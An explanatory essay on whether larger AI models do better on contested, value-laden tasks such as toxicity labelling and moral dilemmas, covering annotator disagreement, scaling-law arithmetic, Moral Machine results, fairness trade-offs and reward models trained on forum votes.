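# Does scale help AI on value-laden tasks with no ground truth?

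## What scale means, and what counts as improvement when judges disagree

Neural networks tend to improve as developers make them larger, train them on more data and use more computing power. The evidence for this is strongest on tasks with a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on what judges think, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that passes its tests. Developers also use these models to flag toxic comments, rate decisions as fair or unfair, and advise people on how to treat one another. On many such questions, competent people who have read the same instructions give different answers. Whether scale helps on these tasks too is in dispute, partly because "helps" can mean several different things.

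Suppose ten annotators, people who label examples for training or testing a model, read a comment posted under a news article. They follow the same guidelines, but six call it toxic and four do not. If another ten would split in much the same way, the comment is a contested item.

Real datasets contain many comments like this one. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes a collection of about two million comments from a closed commenting platform. At least ten annotators rated each comment, and the dataset stores the fraction who called it toxic, which is 0.6 for a six-to-four split. Many users of the data reduce that fraction to a single label, called the majority label. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), any comment at 0.5 or above becomes "toxic" and anything lower "non-toxic", so the six-to-four comment gets the same label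 as one that every annotator called toxic. Keeping the 0.6 gives a soft label, which a model can also learn from.

### The forms of scale and the scaling law

Scale can mean model size, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network. It can mean the amount of training data, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Or it can mean computing, which for training is roughly proportional to size times data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and proposed a formula for how well each would do:

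L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong prediction is penalized heavily. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants fitted to the experiments. A and a determine how fast the loss falls as N grows, and B and b do the same for D. E is the loss that remains when N and D both grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that even an ideal predictor would face.

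The constants in the original paper were off because the fitting program stopped too early and the published values were rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted them and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their formula, with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D). With the refitted constants, its size term is 0.081, its data term is 0.075 and its total loss is 1.974. Making both N and D ten times larger lowers the loss to 1.886 but takes a hundred times the computing, because training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. This eliminates more than half of the loss that scale could remove, while E stays at 1.817.

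The formula has held up as an approximation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it errs when a model is very large or very small relative to its data, and they added an exponent that lets size and data interact. Their version keeps E. It is less settled how far E is above zero for text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the formula with a rival whose limit can approach zero, and argues that a long enough preceding passage nearly determines what comes next. That argument doesn't help with the toxic comment, because the annotators have all read the same words and still disagree.

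Two things complicate any comparison of "bigger" with "smaller" models. First, a small model may have been trained on more data per parameter than a large one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that about 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often go far past it to get a small model that is cheap to run. Second, the formula leaves out inference-time compute, which a model uses while answering, for instance on long written reasoning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, credit it with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, where answers can mostly be checked.

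### The floor under a split

If a model gives a single answer about the comment and is scored against a randomly drawn annotator, "toxic" is right 60% of the time and "not toxic" 40%. Those are the only two answers, so the model's expected accuracy can't exceed 60%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the general rule that the error on an item is at least one minus the share of its most popular label.

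Letting the model answer with a probability does not remove the floor. If it gives "toxic" a probability q, its expected loss is

−[0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)]

This is the cross-entropy between the annotators' split and the model's forecast, and it reaches its minimum of 0.673 nats when q is exactly 0.6 (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). A forecast of 0.9 gives 0.984 nats, and a forecast of 0.99 gives 1.848. A forecast of 0.5 gives 0.693, barely more than the minimum. On an item like this, knowing the population's exact split improves the score very little over a coin toss, while overconfidence makes it much worse.

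Neither N nor D appears in these calculations. The 0.673 is a floor on the loss for this comment, as E is for text, but it depends on what the model gets to see. Inoshita ties it to a particular population of annotators, set of guidelines, kind of input and list of labels. If all six who objected belonged to a group that the comment insults, and the other four did not, a model told each annotator's group could in principle predict every label correctly. Extra information about who is judging can therefore lower the floor in a way that extra parameters cannot.

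It is hard to estimate how much of a real system's error comes from the floor, because most datasets have few annotators per item. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled for emotion, has 3.41 on average. Inoshita cautiously concludes that at least about 33% of a representative classifier's error on this dataset is irreducible. Other reasonable estimators put the share between 38% and slightly over 100%, which suggests that three votes per item are too few for a precise estimate. A larger classifier had an error of 38.6%, against 38.2%, 38.8% and 41.9% for three smaller ones. That is consistent with a floor, but all four are small by current standards, and the comparison cannot show where the floor is.

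Scoring against the majority label removes the 60% limit, because a model that labels the comment toxic gets full marks if most raters did too. But the majority label depends on which raters were chosen. If 60% of the population would call the comment toxic, a randomly chosen panel of three will have a "not toxic" majority 35% of the time. A panel of ten will have one 17% of the time and will tie another 20% of the time.

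### Three things that "help" can mean

A larger model might predict the majority label more often. It might more closely predict the human distribution, meaning the spread of answers that a stated population gives. Or it might reach wiser or better-reasoned conclusions than the people who labelled the data.

A model can get better at predicting the majority label while getting worse at estimating how many readers would object. Suppose a small model puts the chance that an annotator calls the comment toxic at 0.45 and a large one puts it at 0.95, when the true share is 0.60. Only the large model gets the majority label right, but its estimate is 35 percentage points from the true share, while the small model's is 15 points away. The large model's cross-entropy is also worse, at 1.229 compared with 0.718.

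Judging better is the hardest of the three to measure, since it needs a standard other than how many people agree. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to human annotators and several models and asked for reasons as well as verdicts. Three leading models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items, but their reasons matched less well. On everyday moral cases, the average overlap in chosen principles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 between two annotators, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 among the leading models. The gap between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, and people disagree about reasons too. Still, a high match on verdicts doesn't show what a model would do when those different reasons lead to different verdicts. Machidon and colleagues treat the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as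 moral ground truth". A departure from it might be a mistake or might reflect something the annotators missed, and the score is the same in either case.

### Verdict and forecast

A model can be asked for its own verdict ("Is this comment toxic?") or for a forecast of other people's verdicts ("What percentage of annotators would call this comment toxic?"). A pollster who finds the comment harmless can still forecast 60% and be right. Similarly, a model can always answer "toxic" to the first question and "60%" to the second without contradicting itself.

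Studies of disagreement differ in how they measure the spread of a model's answers, and the results depend on the method. Some read the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer, while others ask the question many times and count the replies. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models predict the answers of groups of people, used the first method for models not trained to follow instructions and asked the instruction-trained models to state percentages.

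Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two methods in 120 matched settings. In one, the model stated the share of annotators who would say yes. In the other, it named the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers used the frequencies of its answers as its distribution. On randomly chosen items, stating the share came closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of the settings, but it was better at predicting the majority label in only 28.3%. A model's measured performance can therefore change with the question it is given, even when its size stays the same.

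### The measures

Accuracy against the majority is the share of items on which the model's label matches the majority label. When one label is rare, a model can score well without ever predicting it. About 8% of Civil Comments are labeled "toxic", so a program that never flags anything is about 92% accurate. F1 corrects for this by combining precision (the share of flagged comments that the majority labeled toxic) with recall (the share of majority-toxic comments that the model flagged). Suppose the majority labels 3 of 10 comments toxic, and a model flags 4, including 2 of those 3. Its accuracy is 7/10, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.57. A model that flags nothing also has an accuracy of 7/10, but its F1 is zero.

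Total variation distance measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the human one: add up the absolute differences over all the answers and halve the sum. For a split of 0.6 and 0.4 and a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1, that is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. With only two answers it is simply the gap between the two percentages, and Ni and colleagues report its average under the name DistAlign, where lower is better. Hu and colleagues turn the distance into a score on which 100 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than spreading the probability evenly. An even spread is 0.1 away from the six-to-four split, so a forecast of 0.65, at a distance of 0.05, would score 50. The forecast of 0.9 would score −200. (In practice they divide by the average distance across a whole dataset, which tames such extremes.)

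The last measure is how well a model predicts which items people disagree about. For a yes-or-no label, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. The variance is 0.24 for the six-to-four comment, zero for a unanimous one, and never more than 0.25. Researchers compute each item's variance from the human answers and from the model's forecasts, then correlate the two. Suppose 60%, 90% and 100% of people call three comments toxic, and the model forecasts 80%, 90% and 95%. The human variances are 0.24, 0.09 and 0, and the predicted ones are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0475. The correlation is above 0.99, although the forecast for the most contested comment is off by 20 points. Ni and colleagues point out that the measure also doesn't distinguish a majority for yes from a majority for no, since 20% and 80% have the same variance. It is therefore useful for deciding which comments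 to send to a human reviewer but of little use for predicting the reviewer's judgment.

### The human ceiling

A score of 0.5 on any of these might be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how noisy the human data are. The usual yardstick is the human ceiling, which is how well one sample of people predicts another from the same population. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 predict the answers to 22 new questions in a Baltimore survey before anyone had fielded them. They then split the 1,161 real respondents into random halves a thousand times. When they ranked the questions by average answer, the two halves correlated at 0.98, and the model's ranking correlated with the real one at 0.71. When they ranked them by variance, the figures were 0.92 and 0.31. The model was well below the ceiling on both rankings. But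 on how the answers of full-time workers and unemployed people differ, the halves agreed at only 0.55, so the model's 0.51 against a half-sample was close to the ceiling.

Judgments of everyday norms have the same kind of ceiling. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), the reliability ceiling for differences between societies averages 0.90, so about a fifth of the measured variance between societies is sampling noise.

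"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a model can exceed it without any special insight. If the true share for the comment is 60%, one panel of ten will miss another panel's percentage by 17 points on average, while a model that predicts 60% will miss it by 12. A model can easily beat a small panel this way, because the panel's percentage has its own sampling error.

### Post-training and the three positions

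Most chat models go through post-training, which follows the initial learning from text and is where human preferences enter most directly. Annotators compare two responses to the same request and pick one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many of these picks to give any response a single score. The gap between two scores typically represents how often people prefer one response to the other, so a six-to-four preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the chat model so that its responses get high scores. Machidon and colleagues trace the method to Christiano and colleagues, who replaced hand-written rewards with pairwise human comparisons, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who used it to make smaller models that people preferred to much larger models trained without it. Comparing a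 small model with a large one may therefore be, in part, a comparison of their post-training.

Some expect scale to help because larger models have absorbed more human writing and so should come closer to human moral judgment. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that this improvement stalls. A scaling law describes a metric, which is only a proxy for quality as some population sees it, and a system that reaches more communities runs into more conflicting ideas of quality. On a third view, scale is the wrong remedy because a platform must still leave a disputed comment up or take it down. An aggregation rule determines which, and this is the procedure, stated or hidden, that turns many people's judgments into one.

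## The case that scale helps: larger models come closer to human moral preferences

The argument that scale helps starts from how language models learn. In training, a model might have to predict each next word of a quarrel on an advice forum. Its predictions improve if it has learned what people condemn, what they excuse, and how this varies between kinds of people. It can learn this without anyone deciding who in the quarrel is right. If six in ten replies to stories like this one blame the husband, the model gets the lowest loss by giving blame for the husband a probability of 0.6, as with the toxic comment. On this view, what people value and how they differ are regularities in text, much like grammar, and a better predictor of text should learn more of them.

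This supports a claim about models' forecasts of people's answers more directly than one about their own verdicts, since a model can predict how people split and still take one side. Larger models do make better forecasts on SimBench. However, the best-known scaling law for moral judgment is based on models' verdicts.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected the human data for *The Moral Machine experiment* through a website, which recorded 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

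The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six concern who the characters are: humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The other three are whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the difference between the probability of sparing characters with an attribute and that of sparing characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. The AMCE for youth is 0.49, which means people spared the young over the old about 75% of the time, since one side always survives. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong, while those for women and for pedestrians were weak.

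Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put written versions of these dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Standard models answered 10,000 dilemmas and slower reasoning models answered 5,000. Takemoto computed the nine AMCEs for each model and measured how far they lay from the human ones:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

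Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human effects, so D is zero only if all nine match.

An earlier study of 52 models helps show what these distances mean. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) found that GPT-4 came closer to human preferences than any other model family, at distances of 0.6 to 0.8. It mostly had the same preferences as people, but much stronger ones. Its AMCEs for species and number of lives were above 0.9, against about 0.6 for humans, which means that it spared humans over pets more than 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. It also differed from people by about 0.3 on gender, legality and fitness, and by 0.4 on pedestrians versus passengers. These six gaps alone give a distance of 0.78.

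For comparison, a program that tossed a coin for every dilemma would have all its AMCEs near zero, so its distance from humans would be about the length of the human vector. That length is between 1.1 and 1.2, based on the rounded human values in the 2025 study.

### The scaling law

Takemoto found that distance falls with model size S as a power law:

D ∝ S^−0.10

The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and the fit explains half of the variance in log distance (R² = 0.50). Increasing parameters tenfold cuts D by about 21% (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Halving D takes about a thousand times as many parameters (2^(1/0.10) = 2^10), or roughly 550 times as many if the exponent is one standard error higher and 2,200 if it is one lower. For the largest models in the sample, halving D would take about a quadrillion parameters.

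Text prediction improves much faster with size. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times the parameters removes 55% of the size term. The comparison is rough because their formula also includes E, the loss that scale can't remove, and Takemoto's law has no such term. If scale also can't remove some of the distance from human preferences, the rest may be shrinking faster than an exponent of 0.10 suggests. The curve's shape is uncertain too, because a logarithmic curve, on which each tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by the same amount rather than the same percentage, fits nearly as well (R² = 0.47).

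Something else that large models share could explain the trend. To check this, Takemoto fitted statistical models that let each family of language models have its own starting level and slope. The exponent stayed at about 0.10, and rose to 0.12 with every control included. Release date had no significant effect (p = 0.76), which counts against the idea that newer training methods explain the trend. But 95% of the language models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for such an effect to show up. Most of the models' developers haven't disclosed their training data, so Takemoto couldn't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more or better text.

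Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially small models. With size measured in billions of parameters, Takemoto's coefficients imply that reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% for a one-billion-parameter model, 20% at ten billion and 9% at a hundred billion, with no benefit by around 500 billion. They also imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by 14% for reasoning models, compared with 24% for standard models. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of the ability that reasoning adds.

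Larger models do tend to be closer to human moral preferences, but individual models vary considerably around that trend. Even after size and model family are accounted for, a typical model's distance from human preferences differs from the trend line by 20% to 25%, about the same as the effect of a tenfold change in size. Individual releases can differ by much more. In the 2025 study, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a distance of 0.8, while its successor Llama 3.1, at the same size, had a distance of 1.6. Under the scaling law, an increase that large corresponds to a thousandfold reduction in size.

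Some of the model sizes are uncertain, since Takemoto had to use published estimates for the GPT and Claude models. These estimates probably don't create the trend, because bin Ahmad and Takemoto left proprietary models out of their size analysis and still found a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance, though this is weaker than the −0.73 across all 75 configurations. The 75 configurations are also not fully independent, because some are successive versions of one model or the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

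### What a shorter distance means

Larger models may come closer to human preferences partly because they read the dilemmas more accurately. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked Google's PaLM 2 why it had chosen to save the smaller of two groups. The model frequently answered that this would "result in the death of fewer people", which was false. A model that miscounts the victims can appear to have unusual values. But counting victims is a task with a ground truth, and few people dispute that scale helps with such tasks.

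The coin toss supports the same conclusion. Takemoto's fitted line starts at a distance of about 1.4 for a one-billion-parameter model and reaches the coin's 1.1 to 1.2 between 4 and 11 billion parameters. Below that size, the typical model is further from human preferences than a program with no preferences. So a good part of the curve describes small models losing odd or confused leanings. The line's fall from 1.1 to 0.7 between about 10 billion and 1,000 billion parameters better supports the argument from text.

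Even there, the test can't show that text prediction is responsible. Takemoto favoured models tuned to follow instructions, because untuned ones often give unreliable answers to conversational prompts. Post-training may have moved the larger models towards or away from common moral preferences. A cleaner test would compare the probabilities that untuned models of different sizes, trained on the same text, give to each answer.

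The target is also a problem because it is a single average that hides differences between countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in one made up largely of Latin American countries. A model that matches the world average on age may therefore match neither cluster. The participants also chose for themselves to visit the website, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries.

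The average is a fair guide to which way people lean. None of the six personal characteristics that Awad and colleagues examined, which included age, income and politics, reversed the direction of any preference. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a later study of different dilemmas, also found a shared pattern, though its strength differed substantially between countries. But D depends on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, and countries differ most in strength.

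A perfect match to the human average wouldn't show that a model reproduces human disagreement either. Suppose that in every dilemma between humans and pets, one person in five spares the pets, so people spare the humans 80% of the time. A model could reach the same 80% by always saving the humans in four-fifths of the dilemmas and always saving the pets in the rest, perhaps those where the humans are crossing illegally. Its AMCE for species would match the human one, but it wouldn't reproduce the split on any single dilemma. Matching the split is a separate goal, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "distributional pluralism".

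Models do poorly on that goal when people are divided. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved acceptably. They asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human judgments and compared the shares that were "acceptable". The models came close to the human share where at least 90% of readers agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models missed it by about 34 percentage points on average. Where the majority was under 60%, always predicting an even split would have missed by at most 10 points. The models often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable". Repeated questioning shows what a user who asks for moral advice is likely to get, but it may understate how well the models can estimate human opinion, since Ni and colleagues got closer to the human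 distribution by asking for percentages.

The average human preference is also not a standard of good judgment. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed a rule against distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. A model that followed this rule would have an AMCE of zero for age, which would move it away from the human vector. People also favoured executives over homeless people, and a model would have to adopt that preference too to reach a distance of zero.

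### Models compared with individual annotators

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared three large models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, with individual people rather than with an average. Nearly 700 annotators had made more than 250,000 annotations on over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, marking whether each text expressed any of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models did the same task.

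Skorski and Landowska didn't take the majority label as correct. They used a version of the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that assumes every text has a hidden true label and every annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors. It estimates both together. The probability that a text's true label is k is proportional to

π_k × θ_1k × θ_2k × … × θ_Jk

where π_k is how common label k is overall, and θ_jk is how often annotator j gives the answer they gave when the truth is k. Suppose half of all texts express care, and each annotator misses half of those texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Two annotators say a text doesn't express care and one says it does. The likelihood of these answers is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if it does express care and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if it doesn't. That makes care 61% likely, although the majority said no.

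By this standard, the models typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral concerns that the method inferred were present, while people missed 52.7%. However, the models raised more false alarms, at 16.1% against 10.1% for people. Subtracting the average of the two error rates from one gives a balanced accuracy of about 82% for the models and 69% for people. On whether a tweet had any moral content at all, though, the three models ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles.

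The study is good evidence that large models can recognise moral language about as well as careful annotators. It is weaker evidence about contested judgment, because whether a writer appeals to loyalty is easier to settle than whether loyalty should win. The method also treats disagreement as error by design, so it rates an annotator with an unusual but consistent idea of fairness as unreliable. However, an independent expert reviewed a selection of texts where the models had found much more moral content than people had, and sided with the models in most of them, which suggests that many of the human misses were real. The study does not isolate the effect of scale, because its three models come from different developers and it includes no smaller versions of them.

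### Earlier work and newer models

Before these studies, researchers mostly scored models against fixed moral labels. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, welfare and everyday morality. The same year, Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgments. Both projects treated morality largely as a set of shared answers for a model to learn.

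Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether models trained with RLHF could avoid harmful outputs, such as stereotypes, when told to. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with more parameters and more RLHF. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes in its title that the ability needs a model that large. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and can't use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance stabilizes over repeated rounds of correction, which they attribute to the instructions activating moral concepts that make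 the model less uncertain. Reducing uncertainty is useful for avoiding stereotypes, but it could do harm on contested items, where the right forecast is uncertain.

Results on size are mixed for newer models. Machidon and colleagues used 500 moral questions from ETHICS to compare two pairs of open models, each with a 12-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter version. Agreement with the human majority rose from 78.5% to 85.9% for Google's Gemma but barely changed for GaMS, a Slovene-centred family based on Gemma (79.9% to 80.0%). Nearly all of Gemma's gain came from questions about which of two options produces more welfare, where the smaller model scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, and the larger one 87.9%. Both Gemma models averaged 85% over the other four areas, though the larger one was eight points worse on justice.

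*MoReBench* (2025) tests the quality of moral reasoning rather than agreement with a verdict. Experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as considerations that a good analysis should mention, and an AI judge checked models' written reasoning against them. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families compared by size. Larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less text to score. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But the adjustment divides the score by the length, so an analysis twice as long must score twice as high to tie. This may favour short answers as much as the original scoring favoured long ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark and attributed part of the models' low scores to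 the wording and coverage of the criteria. It concludes that current models can identify and weigh moral considerations in structured dilemmas, and that future tests should give people the same tasks and accept more than one reasonable line of argument.

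## The case that scale stalls where there is no shared answer

Takemoto measured every model against one set of human averages. Diaz and Madaio argue that a scaling law built on a single standard may not hold for everyone a model affects. If people disagree about what deserves a high score, rising scores show improvement only by the standards of the people whose idea of quality the scoring reflects.

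The metric in a scaling law is only a proxy for quality. It consists of a formula, such as accuracy, and a sample of data from some set of people. Diaz and Madaio argue that the way researchers collect the sample determines whose judgments the metric reflects. They reason that a larger sample takes in more communities, some of which have incompatible ideas of what a good output is, so the risk that a single metric conflicts with some community's values grows with the dataset.

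Incompatible ideas of quality are a different problem from unequal accuracy. Speech recognition systems have made more errors for speakers of African-American Language than for others, but everyone involved wants an accurate transcript, and more recordings of those speakers might help produce one. When two communities want opposite labels for the same comment, no amount of data from them will produce a label that satisfies both.

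### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose a platform has 100 comments to label. Four-fifths of its readers belong to a majority group and one-fifth to a minority group. The groups agree about 70 of the comments and want opposite labels on the other 30. A small model labels the disputed comments roughly at random, while a larger one has learned the platform's majority labels well.

| | Small model | Larger model | Perfect match to the majority label |
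|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed comments labelled correctly (of 70) | 56 | 63 | 70 |
| Disputed comments labelled as the majority wants (of 30) | 15 | 27 | 30 |
| Score by the majority's standard | 71 | 90 | 100 |
| Score by the minority's standard | 71 | 66 | 70 |
| Average over all readers | 71 | 85.2 | 94 |

The average score rises by 14 points from the small model to the larger one, while the minority's score falls by 5. The larger model matches the minority's view on 7 more of the comments the two groups agree on, but on 12 fewer of the disputed ones. Even a model that matched the majority label perfectly would score slightly lower with the minority than the small model did. To score 100 with both groups, a model would need information about who is reading.

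The weakest step in the argument is the claim that larger samples bring greater conflict. A community that makes up 1% of a population has about a 39% chance of appearing in a random sample of 50 people and a 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 500. But its expected share of the sample is 1% either way, and the larger sample only reveals a conflict that already existed. Conflict does grow when the population itself widens. Diaz and Madaio describe this more realistic case, in which a product's early users resemble one another and its later users don't. A bigger training set doesn't have to widen the population, since a developer can train on ten times as much text and still test on the same thousand comments.

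Diaz and Madaio also compare the problem to the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as developers add more, because the languages compete for its parameters. They suggest that the values of different communities compete in a similar way. A larger model would relieve a shortage of parameters, but values pose a further problem. A request to a multilingual model shows whether to answer in French or Swahili, whereas the input to a toxicity filter usually doesn't show whose standard to apply. Size should therefore help where the input identifies the community, but not where communities want different answers to the same input.

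The paper contains no experiments but suggests some. Researchers could plot a separate scaling curve for each community, using data that the community collected or labelled. They could also report how well a model serves the worst-off group by that group's own standards. In the table, that score falls from 71 to 66 and then rises to 70, while the average climbs steadily.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

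Conflicts over fairness can arise even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which loan applicants will default, and refuses those it flags. Of 100 applicants from the north of a city, 50 would default. Of 100 from the south, 20 would. Three demands all sound fair:

- A flag should be equally reliable in both districts.
- The model should catch the same share of defaulters in both.
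- Applicants who would repay should run the same risk of a wrongful refusal in both.

Let p be the share of applicants in a district who would default, r the share of those defaulters that the model catches, and v the share of flags that are correct. Among n applicants, the model catches npr defaulters. Since these make up a share v of all flags, there are npr/v flags, and npr(1 − v)/v of them are mistaken. Dividing by the n(1 − p) applicants who would repay gives the rate of wrongful refusals:

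f = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × r

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in a 2017 study of tools that predict reoffending. If v and r are the same in both districts but p differs, f must differ too, unless the model makes no mistaken flags or catches nobody. With v and r both at 80%, the bank wrongly refuses 10 of the 50 northern applicants who would repay (20%) but only 4 of the 80 southern ones (5%). It could equalise the two rates by wrongly refusing 16 southerners, but then only half of its southern flags would be correct.

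A better model narrows this particular conflict. If v and r both rise to 98%, the rates of wrongful refusal fall to 2% and 0.5%, so the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5. A perfect predictor would satisfy all three demands. Whether a borrower defaults is a matter of fact, and more data or a larger model may well help predict it.

A perfect predictor would refuse 50 northerners and 20 southerners, which wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the bank should refuse the same share of applicants in both districts. Choosing between equal refusal rates and equal error rates means deciding what fairness requires, and a more accurate forecast doesn't settle that. Labeling toxicity is harder still because no single label can match every annotator when they disagree. Even the conflicts that perfect prediction would remove are therefore likely to persist.

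People also have to decide which groups to compare. Diaz and Madaio cite research by Sambasivan and colleagues, who found that algorithmic fairness in India depends on divisions such as caste and religion, while popular fairness measures grew out of American anti-discrimination law. A model could keep improving on those measures without anyone checking how it treats people of different castes.

### Early evidence on size and social bias

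BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 language tasks, reported that measured social bias typically rose with model size when the context was ambiguous. For example, a model might read about a grandfather and his grandson and be asked which of them had trouble with a phone, when the passage gives no clue. A larger model has probably learned more of the stereotypes in its training text, so it may be more likely to name the grandfather.

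This finding is now mostly of historical interest. The BIG-bench paper found that suitable prompts could reduce the bias, and Ganguli and colleagues later found something similar when they told large models to avoid stereotypes. The grandfather question also has a correct answer, which is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. Developers can train a model to give that answer without resolving any disagreement about values.

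Adding training data can have a similar effect. Diaz and Madaio cite Birhane and colleagues (2024), who studied models trained on LAION, a family of datasets of captioned web images. As the datasets grew, the models became more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. But those labels were plainly wrong, so the study doesn't show what happens when competent judges disagree.

### WorldPM: the same models on checkable and subjective tests

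*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, provides a more direct comparison. The researchers trained reward models on votes from public forums and tested them on tasks with correct answers and on tasks where judges chose the response they liked better.

Each training example was a post with two replies, and the reward model learned to give a higher score to the reply with more net votes. Wang and colleagues first compared three forums, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs from each. They tested how well each model predicted which of two answers users had chosen on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing AI models. The StackExchange model was right 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did just as well as the full StackExchange model,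 at 62.9%. People's ideas of a good answer evidently have something in common across subjects.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once per model. They tracked the loss on 12 other test sets during training.

| Type of test | What the model had to do | Effect of more training pairs |
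|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Spot planted errors and answers that were off-topic or incomplete | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following | The 1.5B model improved on none, the 7B model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 72B model improved on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Match the choices of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every size |

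The 7B and 72B models also performed about equally well on the subjective tests. One of those tests is weak evidence about human disagreement, because GPT-4 supplied most of its labels, with some human checking.

A flat curve is not very informative by itself, because disagreement among the judges sets a floor on the loss. But that floor doesn't explain a rising loss. One likely explanation is that the model became more confident in StackExchange's preferences on pairs where the other judges did not share them. From Diaz and Madaio's argument, we would expect this when a model is trained on one community's votes and tested on another's choices.

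### The reply that style hides the benefit

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, at least in part. Many judges like long answers with headings and lists. All the reward models relied on such features more than the forum's voters did, but the larger and longer-trained models relied on them less than the others did. A judge who favours length will therefore give lower marks for this improvement.

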